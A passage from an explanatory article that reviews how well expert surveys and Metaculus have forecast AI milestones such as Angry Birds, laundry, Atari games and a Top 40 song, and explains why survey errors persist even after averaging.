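If something has happened once in eight chances, for example, the rule gives it a 20% probability next time. Metaculus did much better than the rule overall, improving on its score by 1.25. On the 56 questions about AI, the improvement was 0.88, about 30% less. So practiced forecasters had some skill at predicting AI but less than on other subjects, though Alexander notes that the site may have chosen harder questions about AI. Most Metaculus questions also cover a month or a year, much less than the ten years in the song forecast.

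Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. The clearest counterexample is the video game Angry Birds. In 2016, the combined forecast was an even chance that AI would beat the best human players within three years. The 2019 respondents thought it would take about two years, and the 2022 respondents expected it sooner than any other task. AI still hadn't done it by Alexander's review in 2023. Laundry is another example. The 2016 median forecast was late 2021, but AI still couldn't do it well enough in 2023.

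Zhang and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failure at Angry Birds. The task may have been feasible, but the teams that entered the annual competition were mostly from universities and had less computing power than the big labs. Or deep learning may have been poorly suited to a game where the system gets only video, as the organizers suspected. The first reason could apply to songs too. Between Jukebox in 2020 and Suno in 2023, progress on singing may have looked slow partly because few large labs were working on it.

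Respondents to the same 2019 survey also erred in the other direction. They gave AI an even chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games by 2024, but by Zhang and colleagues' count, DeepMind announced a system that did so five to six months after the survey. Trouble telling which problems were nearly solved is a more likely explanation than a general tendency to underestimate AI, which can't account for both errors.

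### What the survey teams said about accuracy

The wide uncertainty that respondents stated in 2016 and 2019 is a good defense of their forecasts. On the fixed-probabilities form, mid-2025 is inside both the 2016 range and the 2019 range of about 2021 to 2032. This defense is weaker for the 2022 survey, whose respondents had given most of the early milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

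Some of the apparent errors may also come from the questions. Zhang and colleagues wanted milestones that were important, easy to understand and possible to check, but admit they couldn't always get all three. They also note that several language tasks might already have been feasible in 2022, but nobody, as far as they knew, had tested the latest models on them. A Top 40 song is even harder to check, because a fair test would need a proper release as well as a good recording.

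The survey teams never presented the forecasts as reliable. In the first paper, Grace and colleagues ask why anyone should expect AI experts to foresee progress, and cite a long-term study in which political experts did worse than simple statistical projections. They reply that progress has been surprisingly regular in some AI tasks and in areas such as computer hardware and solar energy, so experts could extend those trends. Extending trends works less well for songs, because in 2016 there was no obvious measure of how good AI songs were getting.

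Grace and colleagues are more cautious in the 2023 paper, writing that there are signs the respondents are "not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask". One sign is that their answers differ so widely that only a few can be close to the truth. Another is that small changes in wording have large effects. As an extreme example, they cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

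Grace and colleagues still think the forecasts are worth having, because AI researchers know the technology and averaging many poor guesses can produce a fairly good one. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose 38 people's individual errors are typically 10 years in either direction, and they all also guess 5 years too late because none has heard of a promising new method. Averaging reduces the individual part to about 1.6 years (10 ÷ √38), or about 0.6 years with 250 people, but either forecast is still about 5 years late.
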